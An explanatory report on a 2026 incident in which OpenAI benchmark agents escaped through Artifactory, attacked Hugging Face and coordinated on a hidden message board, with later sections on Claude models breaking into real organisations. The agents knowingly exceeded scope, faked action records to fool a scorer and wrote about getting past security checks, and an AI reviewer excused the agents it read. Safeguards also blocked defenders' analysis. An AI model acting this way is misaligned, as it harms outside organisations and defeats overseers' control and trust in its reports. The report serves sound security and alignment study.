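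The agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and, later, run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

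### How each company found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring and published the first account of it, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The disclosure attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't yet know which model was behind it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems, which agents had also been attacking. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now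 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked out this discovery as the best detail in the story.

Published dates for the incident differ slightly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. Forlini's earlier date may come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which begins on 9 July but includes what the agents did on another company's rented machine before they reached Hugging Face. Willison dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, and OpenAI dates it to 17 July.

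### Six weeks of disclosures

The facts came out gradually. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". A week later, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and others in the industry were putting significant pressure on OpenAI to publish its own account.

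The flaws in Artifactory went through the usual security channels. Willison found eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. Some of these flaws were discovered because OpenAI's agents had exploited them, and others because the company used its models to look for more. CVEs catalogue software flaws, so they don't cover the agents' decision to attack another company.

On 5 August OpenAI gave an invited talk at the Black Hat conference. Forlini points out that companies usually release this kind of detail in writing. The speakers were Eric Wallace, who leads an alignment team, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer. In SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), Wallace explains that staff had made some tasks impossible by mistake, in one case because they "accidentally forgot to upload the file". The security professionals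 in the audience therefore heard how the trouble started from an alignment researcher, which is unusual for a talk about a break-in. Dalton warned that criminals would soon use similar groups of agents and told defenders that "we need a similar acceleration in defense".

METR's investigation followed on 26 August, and OpenAI's technical report came out that month too. The accounts ask different questions partly because their writers had different evidence:

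| Account | Main question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | What did the intruder reach, and how can defenders keep up? | Its own logs |
| Hugging Face's timeline, late July | How did the intruder get in and move around? | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| Black Hat talk, 5 August | How did the agents start working together, and what should defenders expect? | OpenAI's logs and quotations from agents' reasoning |
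| METR's investigation, 26 August | Why did agents join in, and did they hide it? | About 1,300 transcripts that include agents' reasoning |
| OpenAI's technical report, August | Which controls failed, and what had training rewarded? | Internal logs and training records |

### The security reading

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the security fundamentals that have mattered for three decades still decide the outcome. In his view, people built a powerful hacking tool, switched off its safeguards and failed to contain it.

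OpenAI's own report has plenty of evidence for this. Until early July, many research tasks shared one Artifactory credential, and Artifactory could reach the internet even though the agents couldn't. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents getting unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

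Schneier asks who should be held responsible, and why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that a student released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread out of control. The comparison fits the damage well but the law less well, because prosecutors could show that Morris meant to get into other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to do that. Any case would probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew after the warnings in May and June, and hardly at all on what the agents were trying to do. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California was suing OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

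When Hugging Face's responders asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards, but the result is awkward because the agents had attacked without them.

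Security organisations drew practical advice from the break-in. SANS, which trains security professionals, told defenders to have a local model tested and ready before an incident. It also recommended planting fake credentials and systems, since agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Hundreds of security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which came out less than a week after OpenAI's first statement. But members of a SANS panel disagreed about how much the break-in changes.

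### The alignment reading

METR's investigators started by asking why the agents attacked Hugging Face, how they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. The investigators could read each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had reasonably inferred from the intruder's actions that it wanted to steal the test solutions. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They were reluctant to use these flags because, from reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability.

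Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face largely to get past a check that OpenAI hadn't set up. As far as METR could tell, an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

The evidence on motive is good but not exact. METR had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent might look for transcripts to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's report still describes the attack mostly as an attempt to steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason for looking there.

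The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part. Other agents had oddly selective scruples. Two were using a machine that agents had already hacked. One of them had come across someone's email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it first asked the board for permission. The other vetoed the email as social engineering.

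Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. They ran experiments that were likely to crash their own task, or set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had finished and could no longer benefit. Other agents pressured them to do this. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A security team wouldn't expect this if it models its attacker as one intruder, or as many intruders who each act only for themselves.

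METR found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, meant to fool the scorer. All of these appeared to be small tests. Agents also wrote often about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but very rarely about hiding from people. None tried to alert a person, and only a handful considered it.

The finding about people has the weakest support. The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. METR noticed that it tended to favor the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face labeled as temporary diagnostics, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had. The evidence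 of cooperation is stronger because the messages themselves survive.

### What training had rewarded

According to The Decoder, METR argued before the investigation that outsiders should also find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI did not include that question, so the only account of the training comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI describes one training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In another task, the agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. It took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded again. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had both become more common during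 training.

The message board had a similar history. Agents had first left notes in Artifactory in May, when one asked whether any other agent had a file it was missing. OpenAI began training the persistent model in June, while that first board was still running. Over one of the training runs, unauthorised information sharing between agents became more serious, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. OpenAI thinks the models had generalised from legitimate training in teamwork. So the agents that built the July board were probably repeating something that had worked before.

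OpenAI's admissions are more believable because it had strong reasons to play this down. But it also chose which examples to publish, and nobody outside the company has checked how typical they are.

The terms of METR's investigation also call for some caution, because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during drafting. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to them except where the report says so.

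Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. The evidence from July shows that a large group of agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes for days without anyone stopping them, but it can't settle her forecast about future models.

### Anthropic's break-ins

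After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests had run in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

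In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It classed this as misaligned behaviour, although a model has some excuse for attacking machines if someone has told it that every machine it can see is part of a game. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

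noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a post on a small firm's blog, sees the September assessment as contradicting the company's explanation in July. TechSpot quotes Anthropic giving both kinds of explanation, a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned". These are compatible. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real companies, and its handling of the evidence explains why it carried on after it had reason to suspect that they were real.

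The two companies' models seem to have failed differently. OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was real and out of bounds, and attacked it anyway. Anthropic's models had been told otherwise and gave too little weight to signs that this was false. OpenAI's agents also tried to deceive a scorer, while Anthropic's apparently deceived nobody. A better sandbox would help in both cases, but training a model to respect limits it already understands is different from training it to notice that it has been misinformed.

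Anthropic was judging its own models, so its finding about concealment needs an outside check. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with it. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, where it couldn't investigate whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern.

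noze also describes a monitor that the model's own reasoning had persuaded. GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake when it accepted the attackers' point of view in METR's analysis. An AI reviewer that reads another model's reasoning gets useful evidence of motive, but it also reads the excuses.

### A repair that lasted two days

The week before the attack provides the best evidence that the security reading is incomplete. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Security staff found that someone had taken it over, with an unauthorised account and plugins. In a sound security response, the staff took the system offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog.

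But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication. When ExploitGym resumed, agents running the same persistent model still faced impossible tasks. They found a new way onto the internet within two days of the rebuild and started another message board later the same day. The staff had closed a security hole without asking why the agents kept looking for one. If they had asked, they might have repaired the tasks or paused the model until they understood its behaviour.

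The containment explanation also fails for an incident that the UK's AISI reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. It hadn't escaped from anything. Companies can't rely on keeping agents offline, because they sell agents that use the internet.

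The alignment reading is also incomplete because it focuses on the agents' aims, and agents with the same aims could have done little harm in a well-isolated environment. OpenAI found in early tests that its usual product instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. But like a prompt injection filter that works 99% of the time, these measures can still fail when there are enough attempts. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and one that broke out could post its method on a board for the others to copy.

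METR's report also covers little about the warnings in May and June, because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. It describes the agents' reasoning in detail but barely explains why people had let them continue.

### Changes at the labs and among defenders

OpenAI has described changes of both kinds. It removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had run and restricted outbound connections. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which separate it from the host computer. It also locked away the persistent model and stopped training it.

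Before July, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly in coding agents that its own staff used. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had told Forlini that looking through agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and wondered why the leading labs didn't do it.

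OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Catching an incident is easier after studying it, so this probably overstates how well the system would handle the next one. The rule about pausing may matter more than the earlier warning, because in June an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue.

OpenAI is also writing a joint response plan that will specify which security and safety staff must take part when a model misbehaves and who can stop the work. This is the clearest sign that the two groups have changed how they work together, though the change is still partly planned and the account comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on the changes, but METR's agreement didn't cover them.

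Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used and, because the attack had run over a weekend, changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which helps approved defenders use its models and may prevent a repeat of the blocked analysis. Security leaders have advised other organisations through groups such as SANS, but there isn't yet much evidence of how many have followed the advice.

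A rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review old test runs, which was itself a change in practice. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders from the tests, but while it lasts, Anthropic can't use those tests to see how Claude behaves with the internet access that many users give it.
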